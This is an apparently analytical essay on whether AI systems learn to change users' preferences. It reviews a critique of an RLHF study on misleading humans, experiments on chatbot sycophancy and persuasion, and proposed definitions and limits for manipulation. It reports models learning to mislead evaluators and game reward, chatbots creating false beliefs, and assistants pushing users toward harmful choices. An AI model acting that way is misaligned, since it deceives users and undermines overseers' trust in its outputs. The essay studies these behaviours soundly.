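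Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind this apparently strong evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. During training, the software cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left 86–88% of the questions without enough information to answer them, and a model can't learn to answer such questions correctly. The reward model saw no passage at all, so it couldn't check the facts but could still reward an argument for sounding good.

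Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three cases, question answering with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas Wen and colleagues had seen no improvement. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, keeping the other changes, the model learned little, but it also didn't raise its reward at the expense of accuracy. So the original result depended on more than the missing text. In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defend their design by arguing that many companies also shorten texts to save computing power, and that real evaluators have no time to check long documents.

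That defence has some force, because people do judge material they can't fully check. But the original paper presented its training as standard practice, and few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer. The paper most likely shows that training against an uninformed judge makes models more persuasive, but not how much this happens in normal RLHF. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or the programming training, where the cuts were milder, so their critique damages the programming result less. It also weakens Williams and colleagues' case, because they cited the human study as support for their simulations. Carroll worked on both papers, and he and his co-authors still hold that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

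### Approval, false beliefs and changed preferences

Most of these results don't involve a change in what anyone wants. The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested won approval by agreeing with views that users already held, as did the model in the politics setting. The therapy users already had the urge that the model encouraged. Encouragement might strengthen an urge, but each conversation ended after one reply, and nobody measured the urge afterwards. The false booking confirmations and the misleading answers in the study by Wen and colleagues worked by creating false beliefs. The couple, for example, still wanted a table but wrongly believed they had one.

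The GPT-4o update is harder to classify. Fuelling people's anger or urging them to act on impulse could change what they want, at least for a while, but OpenAI published no measurements of the update's effects on users.

The advice setting comes closest to a preference shift, since its users began undecided and many ended up doing the harmful thing and being glad of it. But a patient who skips a dose because the model made it sound harmless may still want what she wanted before, to be healthy and comfortable, and be mistaken about the risk. The simulation can't distinguish this from a real change in her preferences because it didn't represent them separately. It estimated how likely she was to act, drew the outcome at random and added it to the conversation. The booking model that talked people out of their plans raises the same question, since someone who no longer wants to go to a film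 festival may have lost interest in the films or may only have changed her beliefs about the subtitles.

Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction, calling what they found "feedback gaming" and reserving "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in preferences or values. They add that the mathematics could describe their results either way. A DR-MDP defines θ broadly enough that the patient who now enjoys skipping her pills has a new θ.

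The same training could also change users' preferences, because it uses only their ratings. In the advice setting, a conversation's score is the average of its two ratings. Suppose an honest first reply leads to ratings of 6 and 6, while a reply that pushes the user towards the harmful action leads to 5 and then 9. The second conversation averages 7, so training makes the pushy reply more likely, although the user liked it less at the time. The calculation is the same whether the 9 came from a false belief, a good mood or a new preference.

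Training can reward a preference shift only if the shift happens and raises the ratings within the part of the conversation that the training scores, and few people acquire a lasting new preference in two messages. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the models did no more harm than with one or two. Their experiments therefore give no direct evidence that current methods can find slow ways to change what someone wants. Rewarding an assistant for users' satisfaction over months would give slow changes time to raise its reward, and its memory of each user would help it learn which changes work on whom.

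## Do conversations with AI change what people want?

Williams and colleagues' models learned to manipulate users who were played by language models. A system can gain by changing real people only if conversations with it change their preferences and they then reward it more. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on this, but most of them measured something close to a preference, such as a judgement about who was right in a quarrel or an intention to apologise, rather than a preference itself.

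### Advice about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) first measures how often chatbots take the user's side. The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, and 6,560 statements about doing something harmful or dishonest, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. Another language model judged whether each answer affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

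The headline result is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which almost certainly means 49 percentage points. On the advice requests, people affirmed the user 39% of the time, and in the paper's chart the models' average is 48 above that baseline. That puts the models at about 87%, more than twice the human rate, whereas a rate 48% higher than 39% would be 58%. On the Reddit posts, the models affirmed the user in 51% of cases and the human rate was 0%, so a relative increase can't be calculated. On the harmful statements, the models affirmed the user in 47% of cases. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49, which matches the reported figure.

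The human rate is zero because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the forum had voted against the person asking. Any model that sometimes disagreed with the forum would score above zero. The percentages for the other two sets leave out answers that took no explicit side. With a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests got an answer that counted.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a supportive or critical chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much the supportive version changed participants' answers on 7-point scales, compared with the critical one.

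| What participants did | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a reply in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Read a reply that they thought came from a person or from an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Discussed their own conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the style of a reply nor its supposed source made a significant difference to these effects, although people trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who got criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got support.

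Feeling in the right is a belief, or at least a judgement, and willingness to apologise is an intention. Cheng and colleagues measured both straight after a single exchange, so the experiments don't show how long either effect lasted. Both effects could occur without any change in what people want. Someone may still want to apologise whenever she is in the wrong, but the chatbot may have convinced her that this time she wasn't. The supportive replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which would make it harder for her to see her own mistake.

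The comparison also had no neutral chatbot, only one that approved and one that disapproved, because people tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. So we can't tell from the results whether the supportive chatbot made people more stubborn or the critical one made them more contrite. Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the answer depends on what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone might have taken the quarrel to a loyal friend instead and heard the same reassurance.

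### Advice about money, fairness and coffee

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included people who got no advice. Each of their 1,510 American participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, many of them for real money. In one, a participant has $3 and chooses how much to send to a stranger. Whatever she sends doubles, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it gets lost. She first states which way she is leaning, then either decides without help or talks to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding. Some chatbots behaved like an ordinary consumer product, and others had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

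Conlon and Schwardmann found that, without a chatbot, people who leaned towards the higher option chose about 1.03 standard deviations more than people who leaned towards the lower one. The ordinary chatbot shrank this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, moving each group about 0.1 towards the other. Few experts had expected this. Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% thought a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

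The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann think the other considerations had more effect, because someone who leans one way has usually given less thought to the reasons against it. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. With the extra instruction, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap between the camps was about the same as with no chatbot.

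Part of the 0.22 reduction may be an artefact. Three of the decisions had only two options, and anything that makes such choices more random will also make the camps' choices more similar. When Conlon and Schwardmann used how certain people were of their choice in those three tasks, instead of the choice itself, the reduction fell to 0.13.

Many of the tasks have no right answer, so people's choices depended partly on what they wanted. But a participant who sends the stranger less money after a chat may be just as generous as before and more aware that the money could get lost. The task that depended most on taste was deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee. It was also the only task where the ordinary chatbot seemed to push people further in the direction they were leaning, although one such result in thirty is about what chance would produce. The typical participant finished all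 ten decisions within an hour, so this experiment doesn't show whether the effects last either.

### Why the results differ

The two experiments disagree mostly because they compare chatbots with different things. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot left the camps 0.18 standard deviations further apart than their less sycophantic one did. So in both experiments, a more agreeable chatbot left people closer to the view they started with. Only Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment could show that an ordinary chatbot, though sycophantic, may still open people's minds more than no advice.

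The subject probably matters too. People's self-respect is more at stake in a quarrel with a sister than in a savings decision, and Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could do more harm where identity or ego is involved. Experiments on political attitudes partly test this. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes experiments by Rathje and colleagues (2025) on polarising topics such as gun rights and abortion, which used an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to be validating and one instructed to be disagreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann report that the ordinary chatbot had no effect on people's attitudes, while the other two sometimes did. An attitude to gun control mixes preferences with beliefs about what gun control achieves.

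The incentive argument requires only that AI can influence people, not that it makes them more extreme, so narrowing the gap between two camps doesn't count against it.

### When the chatbot tries to persuade

Agreeing with someone does little to change what she wants. A system that gained by changing what people want would have to persuade them, so experiments on persuasion test more directly whether it could.

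Conversations with AI can change beliefs. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, the opposite of what happens to Bob in Carroll and colleagues' example. It also cites an experiment on 30 political issues in which GPT-4, when given personal information about participants, persuaded them better than human debaters did.

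One reason may be that people don't bother to argue back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, gave fewer reasons for their own view and were more persuaded. Tomaino's explanation is that arguing makes people think of more reasons for what they already believe, and that they see little point in arguing with an AI they don't expect to persuade. When participants were told that the AI could be persuaded, they argued more and the difference in persuasion shrank. The experiments measured opinions, and Tomaino describes no follow-up.

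Teng and colleagues studied moral judgments, which are closer to preferences. They asked 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong to rate on a 9-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, arguing for leniency if it was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Discussions of four other scenarios avoided morality and served as a control. Participants gave new ratings straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so again about two weeks later.

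| Scenarios | Before | Straight after | After 14–16 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Control (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

This is the best evidence here that a conversation can change evaluations for longer than a day, but the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people answer a second time. The control scenarios are a poor check on this drift because their average started near the middle, so high and low ratings moving inwards would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. The size of the effect remains uncertain because the study had so few people.

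It is also unclear how deep the change went. Participants also rated how severely each wrongdoer should be punished, and two weeks later the chatbot had no overall effect on those ratings. If a participant's moral values had really changed, she would probably want different punishments for people who violate them. The chatbot may instead have led her to imagine mitigating or aggravating facts about the manager.

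The experiment also includes a small test of whether people reward a system for changing them. Participants rated how much they liked each chatbot and how convincing it was, and the persuasive chatbot scored no better than the control on either. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that people didn't notice the persuasion. It also means that the chatbot got no measurable extra approval for changing people's moral judgements.

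### Three weeks with a chatbot

If preferences change slowly, a study of a single conversation could miss the change. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. One group had no chatbot. Participants in the other three groups talked to a chatbot twelve times about personal matters in which they were considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. The chatbot affirmed participants' views in one group, stayed neutral in another and challenged their views in the third.

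Every week, participants rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their chatbot and how inclined to take it to close friends and family. They still rated friends and family higher, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale with the agreeable chatbot than with the neutral one. People with the agreeable chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent just as much time with others and did not differ in intellectual humility.

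An inclination to seek advice from a chatbot is a preference, or close to one, and would be especially valuable to the system. The robot in the office-supplies example gained by making someone care only about paperclips, whereas a chatbot company gains most directly if its users come to prefer the chatbot.

However, the experiment can't show that this preference changed. The survey before the study asked about AI chatbots in general, while the weekly ones asked about the participant's own chatbot, so there is no comparable baseline. The difference between the groups also appeared early and persisted, as one would expect if the agreeable chatbot was simply more pleasant to talk to from the start. The groups may have had the same preferences throughout and answered differently because they were using different chatbots.

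The lower satisfaction with other people is harder to explain in this way, because it concerns the rest of a participant's life. Statistically, about two-fifths of the effect was explained by how close the chatbot came to other people in making participants feel understood. This suggests that the agreeable chatbot raised the standard by which participants judged their friends, which is arguably a change in θ. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had one conversation with an agreeable chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, which hints at the same change. Both effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The longer study compared the agreeable chatbot with a neutral one. It took its last measurements when the three weeks ended, so it doesn't show whether people would return to their earlier standards after they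 stopped using the chatbot.

### Do people reward agreement?

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality than the critical ones. In the live conversations, they also trusted the supportive chatbot more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Some described it as objective or honest when it was only repeating their own view.

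Hall and Hart (2026) found a similar pattern when 438 people each discussed a relationship problem that mattered to them with a chatbot. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, people liked a validating chatbot more than a challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who got the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed answers. An ordinary chatbot with no special instructions had similar effects to the validating one. These are impressions and intentions, and the experiment as Lee describes it did not test whether people's preferences changed or whether any effect lasted.

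Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 participants which of three versions of their chatbot they most wanted to continue with, after short conversations with each. The agreeable version was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

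Conlon and Schwardmann's results appear to contradict all this. After each conversation, they asked participants whether a later one should use the same chatbot, and for a random 1% of participants the answer took effect. People were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the more sycophantic chatbot again than for the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be chance. They also found the more sycophantic chatbot a little less useful and less enjoyable.

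The studies disagree mostly because they compared sycophantic chatbots with different alternatives. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval, and Ibrahim and colleagues had a second AI strip every validating phrase out of the neutral chatbot's answers. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a lot of sycophancy with the amount that people get from ordinary products. Hall and Hart's ordinary chatbot resembled their validating one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people also rated an ordinary chatbot about as highly as two sycophantic versions for respect, satisfaction and trust, but they rated an objective chatbot lower than the ordinary one for respect. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of the discussions, and the objective chatbot moved them towards less agreement with the statement under discussion. Those ratings measure opinions just after a conversation.

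Approval seems to rise with agreeableness until models are about as agreeable as current chatbots, and then level off, as we would expect if developers had already trained their models on people's approval. Conlon and Schwardmann checked 54 other models and found all of them sycophantic, with no clear increase since 2024. A developer who optimises for approval today therefore has a reason not to make models much less agreeable, but perhaps little reason to make them more agreeable.

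### Does the loop close?

Liking an agreeable chatbot is different from rewarding a chatbot for having changed you. Suppose one person spends a few weeks with an agreeable chatbot $A$ and ends up with preferences $\theta_A$. If she had used a neutral chatbot $N$, she would have ended up with $\theta_N$. Write $r(A, \theta)$ for the rating that someone with preferences θ gives to chatbot $A$. The advantage that $A$ has over $N$ then splits into two parts:

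$$r(A, \theta_A) - r(N, \theta_N) = \big[r(A, \theta_N) - r(N, \theta_N)\big] + \big[r(A, \theta_A) - r(A, \theta_N)\big].$$

The first bracket is how much agreeableness raises the chatbot's rating from someone whose preferences it hasn't changed. The second is how much changing that person's preferences raises the rating. Russell's worry applies only if the second bracket is positive, but an experiment that compares people's ratings of two chatbots measures only the sum of the two brackets.

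The first bracket is probably large. The people who chose the agreeable chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment had exchanged only a few messages with it, which left little time for their preferences to change. If the second bracket were also large, the agreeable chatbot's lead in participants' ratings should have grown during the three-week study. It grew only on how understood participants felt, which rose for both the agreeable and the neutral chatbot but faster for the agreeable one. Participants' mood after the conversations and their certainty stayed level or declined slightly.

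This is weak evidence against the loop, because the study lasted only three weeks and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues also set its behaviour with fixed instructions, whereas the incentive to change users would act on a system that developers train on users' reactions. A direct test would have people who had used each chatbot for months rate the same set of agreeable conversations. Higher ratings from the agreeable chatbot's users would show that using it had changed what they reward, but researchers would need to ask separately about their beliefs to show that changed preferences were the cause.

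The evidence is strongest that people reward agreement, at least when the alternative is criticism or strict neutrality. Several teams have found this in experiments, mostly using ratings and stated intentions. There is also good evidence that conversations with AI change beliefs, judgements and choices in the short term. The evidence that they change preferences is much weaker, and comes mainly from the moral ratings of 53 people and a small drop in how satisfied people were with their friends. The evidence is weakest for the idea that people reward a system more *because* it has changed their preferences. None of these experiments set out to test this, and the two that come closest, by Teng and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues, found little sign of it.

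## What separates acceptable influence from manipulation?

Parents hire maths tutors partly so that their children will come to like maths, and people see therapists to stop wanting things that harm them. A rule against AI systems changing anyone's preferences would stop AI tutors and therapists from doing their jobs well, and would rule out much ordinary advice. Designers need a narrower rule that forbids only the influence people have reason to object to.

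Researchers don't agree on what separates acceptable influence from manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four properties that a definition of manipulation could use: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is hidden, and whether the influence does harm.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

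A system has an *incentive* to influence people, in this sense, if doing so increases its reward during training. This test is practical because designers can look for incentives before anyone uses the system, but it matches the ordinary idea of manipulation poorly. A program that sequences a pupil's maths exercises has an incentive to change what the pupil believes, and it would be useless if it didn't change those beliefs. A neural network with random settings could, though it's very unlikely, produce exactly the words that break someone's resolve, even though no training had rewarded it for this.

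Requiring *intent* excludes such accidents. Carroll and colleagues count a system as intending an effect if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. They don't claim that it has a mind. Henry Ashton's more detailed version has four conditions: the system could have acted otherwise, it can observe the result, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and it benefits. The robot in Tian and colleagues' simulations arguably meets all four, because it predicted how pushing would change the person's goal, and the change saved it work.

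Language models are harder to judge. The therapy chatbot of Williams and colleagues learned which replies earned approval, but it has no separate world model that researchers could inspect to see whether it predicts the effects of its replies. This problem also matters for the law, because *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses the same definition of intent to interpret the Act's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques.

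*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. If she knows about the influence, the system is persuading her if she agrees to it and coercing her if she doesn't. Hidden influence can be truthful, as when someone who wants you to miss a flight tells you about recent plane crashes. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines manipulation by an AI system as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the system hides from her.

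If manipulation has to be covert, it is hard to say what the person must be unaware of. Few people could explain how their news feed ranks posts, so a strict reading makes almost every feed covert. Asking people whether a system influenced them doesn't settle it either, because being asked makes them more likely to say yes. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. A gambler, for example, may understand exactly how a slot machine keeps him playing and still not stop.

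The case for considering *harm* separately is that some apparent manipulation does good. Changing the default on an organ-donor form can greatly increase registrations because people tend to leave the form as it is. The change gives nobody a reason to donate, yet it may save lives. One can still object that it bypasses people's judgement, which is itself a harm. A common test of harm is whether the person would have been better off without the action. Applying it to a preference shift requires a baseline and a choice between the person's views of "better off" before and after the shift, so the test depends on an answer to the question it was meant to help with.

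### How the change came about

Another approach is to judge the process by which values change rather than the values that result. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann (2023) argues that only some changes in people's values are legitimate, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate ones nor prevent the legitimate ones.

Suppose the woman who orders dinner through an AI assistant comes to love fish. In one version, she is curious about fish and orders it every Friday until she likes it. In another, the assistant removes everything else from the menu without telling her, until she gets used to fish. She ends up with the same harmless preference, so the result can't explain why the second version is worse. A plausible explanation is that she directed the first change herself and could have stopped on any Friday, but didn't know the second was happening.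 If the assistant kept the full menu but listed fish first because restaurants paid it to, the case would fall somewhere between.

A rule about process is attractive because designers wouldn't have to decide which preferences are better. But influence can be acceptable even when the person can't stop it. Someone may sensibly enter a treatment programme that she can't leave for the first week, and Alice asked her assistant in advance to refuse her later requests for fast food. A rule about process also forbids some good results, such as a system secretly making people less cruel.

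Such a test is difficult to apply to real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can disempower people, includes instructions for telling "value distortion" from legitimate development. The instructions require explicit evidence that the AI caused the user's change of values or her regret about it. Signs of distortion include the user later saying she felt talked into a moral position, or adopting the AI's moral framing wholesale and then rejecting it.

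The caution in these instructions is sensible, since people change their minds for many reasons unrelated to a chatbot. However, the instructions mostly identify people who have since changed their minds back. Once Bob is content as a conspiracy theorist, he doesn't regret the change and believes he made it on his own, so the most complete conversions would not be counted.

### Asking people how they want to change

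Russell suggested that machines should learn people's meta-preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, separate two kinds of preference that this idea combines. They use "meta-preference" for a preference about what one's preferences are or will be, and *preference-change preference* for a preference about how they form. For example, someone may want to enjoy exercise but not want an app to make her enjoy it by making her ashamed of her body.

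In their paper on recommender systems, Ashton and Franklin say that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gave him a taste for them would be helping him. Ashton and Franklin therefore think that penalties on preference shifts and methods based on causal diagrams are insufficient, since neither can distinguish a welcome shift from an unwelcome one without asking the user. They propose that a recommender predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about what a film contains. The recommender could also show users what it has inferred about their tastes, so that they could correct it, for example by saying that a week of 1970s musicals was an anomaly.

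Carroll and colleagues similarly suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, use their answers in its recommendations, and later ask whether they approve of any change. They point out that a platform has a direct conflict of interest with a user who answers "less".

Consent to influence relies on a prediction of its effects, which can be wrong. In simulations by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, the network seriously underestimated how much harm a recommender would do. Meta-preferences can also conflict with first-order preferences, and Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order one. For example, a man who mildly wishes he liked opera but hates listening to it probably doesn't want a year of it. Designers can't avoid this conflict by always favoring what he wants when he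 is calm and reflective, because that already assumes one particular meta-preference. Some people feel that the more emotional parts of their lives show their true preferences.

Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could bypass their remedy by first changing the user's meta-preferences and then getting her consent to everything else. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, although events such as a serious illness can change them. They leave open how easily a recommender could change them.

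### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran's proposal, Constructive Alignment, places five limits on a system that tries to improve a person's well-being. They call these limits "meta-preferences", a term they borrow from Franklin and colleagues but use differently.

They divide preferences into four layers, which can conflict:

- *Short-term wants*, such as comfort or relief.
- *Instrumental goals*, which make some actions worth doing for what they lead to.
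- *Identity*, meaning lasting commitments to being a certain kind of person.
- *Values*, such as security or benevolence, which are more abstract and usually change slowly.

A student nurse may want to watch another episode, need to revise for tomorrow's exam, think of herself as a conscientious person and care about helping others. The preference state $\theta_t$ contains all four layers. Her beliefs about the world form a separate state, $b_t$, which a DR-MDP would include in θ. At each step, the next state of the world, her preferences and her beliefs depends on their current state, the system's action (such as a recommendation) and the form of the interaction. Designers choose that form, including how the system frames options and when it asks for feedback. Both the action and the form can change her preferences, so a company can't attribute every change to the algorithm.

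The system tries to improve her well-being over the whole history τ. Her well-being includes both how well her life goes objectively and how far it satisfies her preferences.

*Inner coherence* limits the conflict between layers:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}.$$

Here $s_t$ stands for the world and her beliefs about it, $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how far the layers recommend incompatible actions, γ can make later conflict count for less, and $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ is the most conflict the designers allow. Kanwal and Tran give the example of someone who works longer hours to support her family, until the hours keep her away from them. The system could help her revise her income goal. But the sum would fall just as far if she stopped caring about her family, so this constraint needs the others. A tight limit could also get in the way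 of therapy by preventing the temporary rise in conflict between Charlie's layers when he begins to question his unhealthy habits of thought.

*Reflective endorsement* limits her dissatisfaction at the end:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}.$$

The left side is large if, by her final preferences $\theta_T$, she would rather things had gone in some other way that was readily available.

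*Bounded influence* limits how far the system's policy π takes her preferences from where they would have been under a baseline policy $\pi_0$. The distance at time $t$ is

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

and the system must satisfy both

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \leq B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(t) \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t.$$

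$B$ is the total *influence budget*. Kanwal and Tran describe $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on the speed of change.

*Epistemic integrity* requires that the expected error in each factual belief behind her preferences not grow. This condition concerns the accuracy of her beliefs rather than of the system's statements, so the truthful stories about plane crashes would violate it if they left her overestimating the danger of flying.

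The paper gives no formula for *empowerment under uncertainty*. When the system is unsure what a person wants, this approach protects her options, including her freedom to develop different preferences later.

### An influence budget in numbers

Suppose θ measures, from 0 to 100, how strongly a reader prefers long articles to short clips. She starts at 60 and would stay there under the baseline feed. The designers set $B = 20$ for the first four weeks and $\delta_{\max} = 6$. The table uses invented numbers to compare two feeds.

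| Feed | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Sum of distances | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow | 58 | 56 | 54 | 52 | 20 | 8 |
| Sudden | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 20 | 5 |

Both feeds stay just within the budget. The slow feed breaks the second limit in week 4, although it never moves her by more than 2 points in a week, while the sudden feed passes despite moving her by 5 points at once. So the formula for $\delta_{\max}$ limits her distance from the baseline, not the speed of change as Kanwal and Tran intend. To limit speed, it would have to compare each week's distance with the previous week's.

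The budget also penalizes lasting changes heavily. The sudden feed uses 5 points every week for as long as the change lasts, so in week 5 it would exceed a fixed budget of 20 unless it brought her back to 60. Similarly, a tutor who gave a pupil a permanent liking for maths would eventually have to undo it to stay within the budget. Designers could avoid this by renewing the budget or by choosing a baseline that includes a good teacher.

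Choosing the baseline gives designers a great deal of power over which feeds pass. If they compare the feeds with a rival company's product that would have steadily lowered her preference to 50, the slow feed's distances add up to only 5 and it passes easily. If they use a good human editor who would have steadily raised her preference to 64, both feeds score 30 and fail.

### Who sets the limits, and who measures?

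Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the budget and the other tolerances open, and say that each involves a moral choice. They concede that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when someone is already heading for addiction or violence. A tight budget around that baseline would stop the system from helping that person. If designers relax the budget for such cases, they have to decide whose preferences need correcting.

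Both hidden states, $\theta_t$ and $b_t$, are also hard to measure. In the kidney study of Keswani and colleagues, people sometimes gave different answers when asked the same question again, so one user's answers may vary by more than a small budget allows. Averages over many users would be more reliable, but they would hide large changes in individual users. Asking people about their preferences can also change them, since people often construct their preferences while answering. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. A weekly survey meant to monitor influence on users' values could therefore influence those values too.

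A system can also manufacture the final self's endorsement, and the other limits won't always prevent it. Consider a companion chatbot whose user comes to prefer its company to her friends'. It tells her nothing false and changes her slowly enough to stay within its budget. She no longer values friendship much, so her layers agree, and she is content with how things have gone. Only the empowerment constraint might rule this out, and only if the system was unsure what she wanted. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require endorsement over a period instead of at the end, which would at least take some of her earlier selves' views into account.

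They call their mathematics a sketch, and for now it is mainly useful for making designers state their choices. They also suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence. For example, an AI companion that remembers years of conversation probably needs an influence budget, while a spell-checker hardly does.

### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, abandons preference satisfaction as the target of alignment. It grants that some changes make preferences better informed, and that a system could aim at what someone would want if she knew more. But preferences also change through drift, deliberate effort or transformative experience, and the later ones needn't be better informed than the earlier ones. In such cases, the preferences themselves don't determine which ones a system should serve.

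Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with norms that suit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest that a good assistant:

- doesn't assume that it knows what the person wants;
- helps her make hard choices without pretending to know which option is best;
- respects her values and lets them develop, without manipulating or restricting them;
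- respects other people, and refuses to harm them for her.

An assistant still has to learn whether she likes fish to know how to help her, but her approval is no longer the measure of whether it has helped.

This approach can distinguish cases that the DR-MDP could not. People expect a personal trainer to tell them to go for a run, but no accepted role for a news service includes turning its readers into conspiracy theorists. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise allows standards that suit a role to override preferences sometimes. However, the list of norms itself includes "without manipulating", so an assistant that follows the list still needs some test of manipulation.

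Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that RLHF already works this way to some extent. A labeler who marks an answer as more helpful or truthful is applying a standard, and may not be reporting what she would enjoy. This is a fair point about hired labelers, but less so about users who press a thumbs-up button. But changing the target doesn't remove the incentive to influence the judge. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators judged correctness, which is clearly a norm, and they still accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained.

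Defenders of preference-based views can best reply that norms also get their authority from preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI to follow norms that the people it affects have negotiated or would agree to, and what people would agree to depends on what they want. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), for example, rejects aggregated preferences as a target but bases its own standards on the kind of AI that people would want on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that agreement has to be fair as well as actual, and that fairness isn't just another preference. They could add that people who disagree about nearly everything else can often agree on a rule.

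Common norms may also suit unusual people badly. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training everyone's assistant on averaged preferences is a form of manipulation because it makes people more alike. She cites an experiment in which the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions rose by nearly 70% after prolonged use of language models. This is influence, though calling it manipulation stretches the word, and a system with uniform norms could have the same effect.

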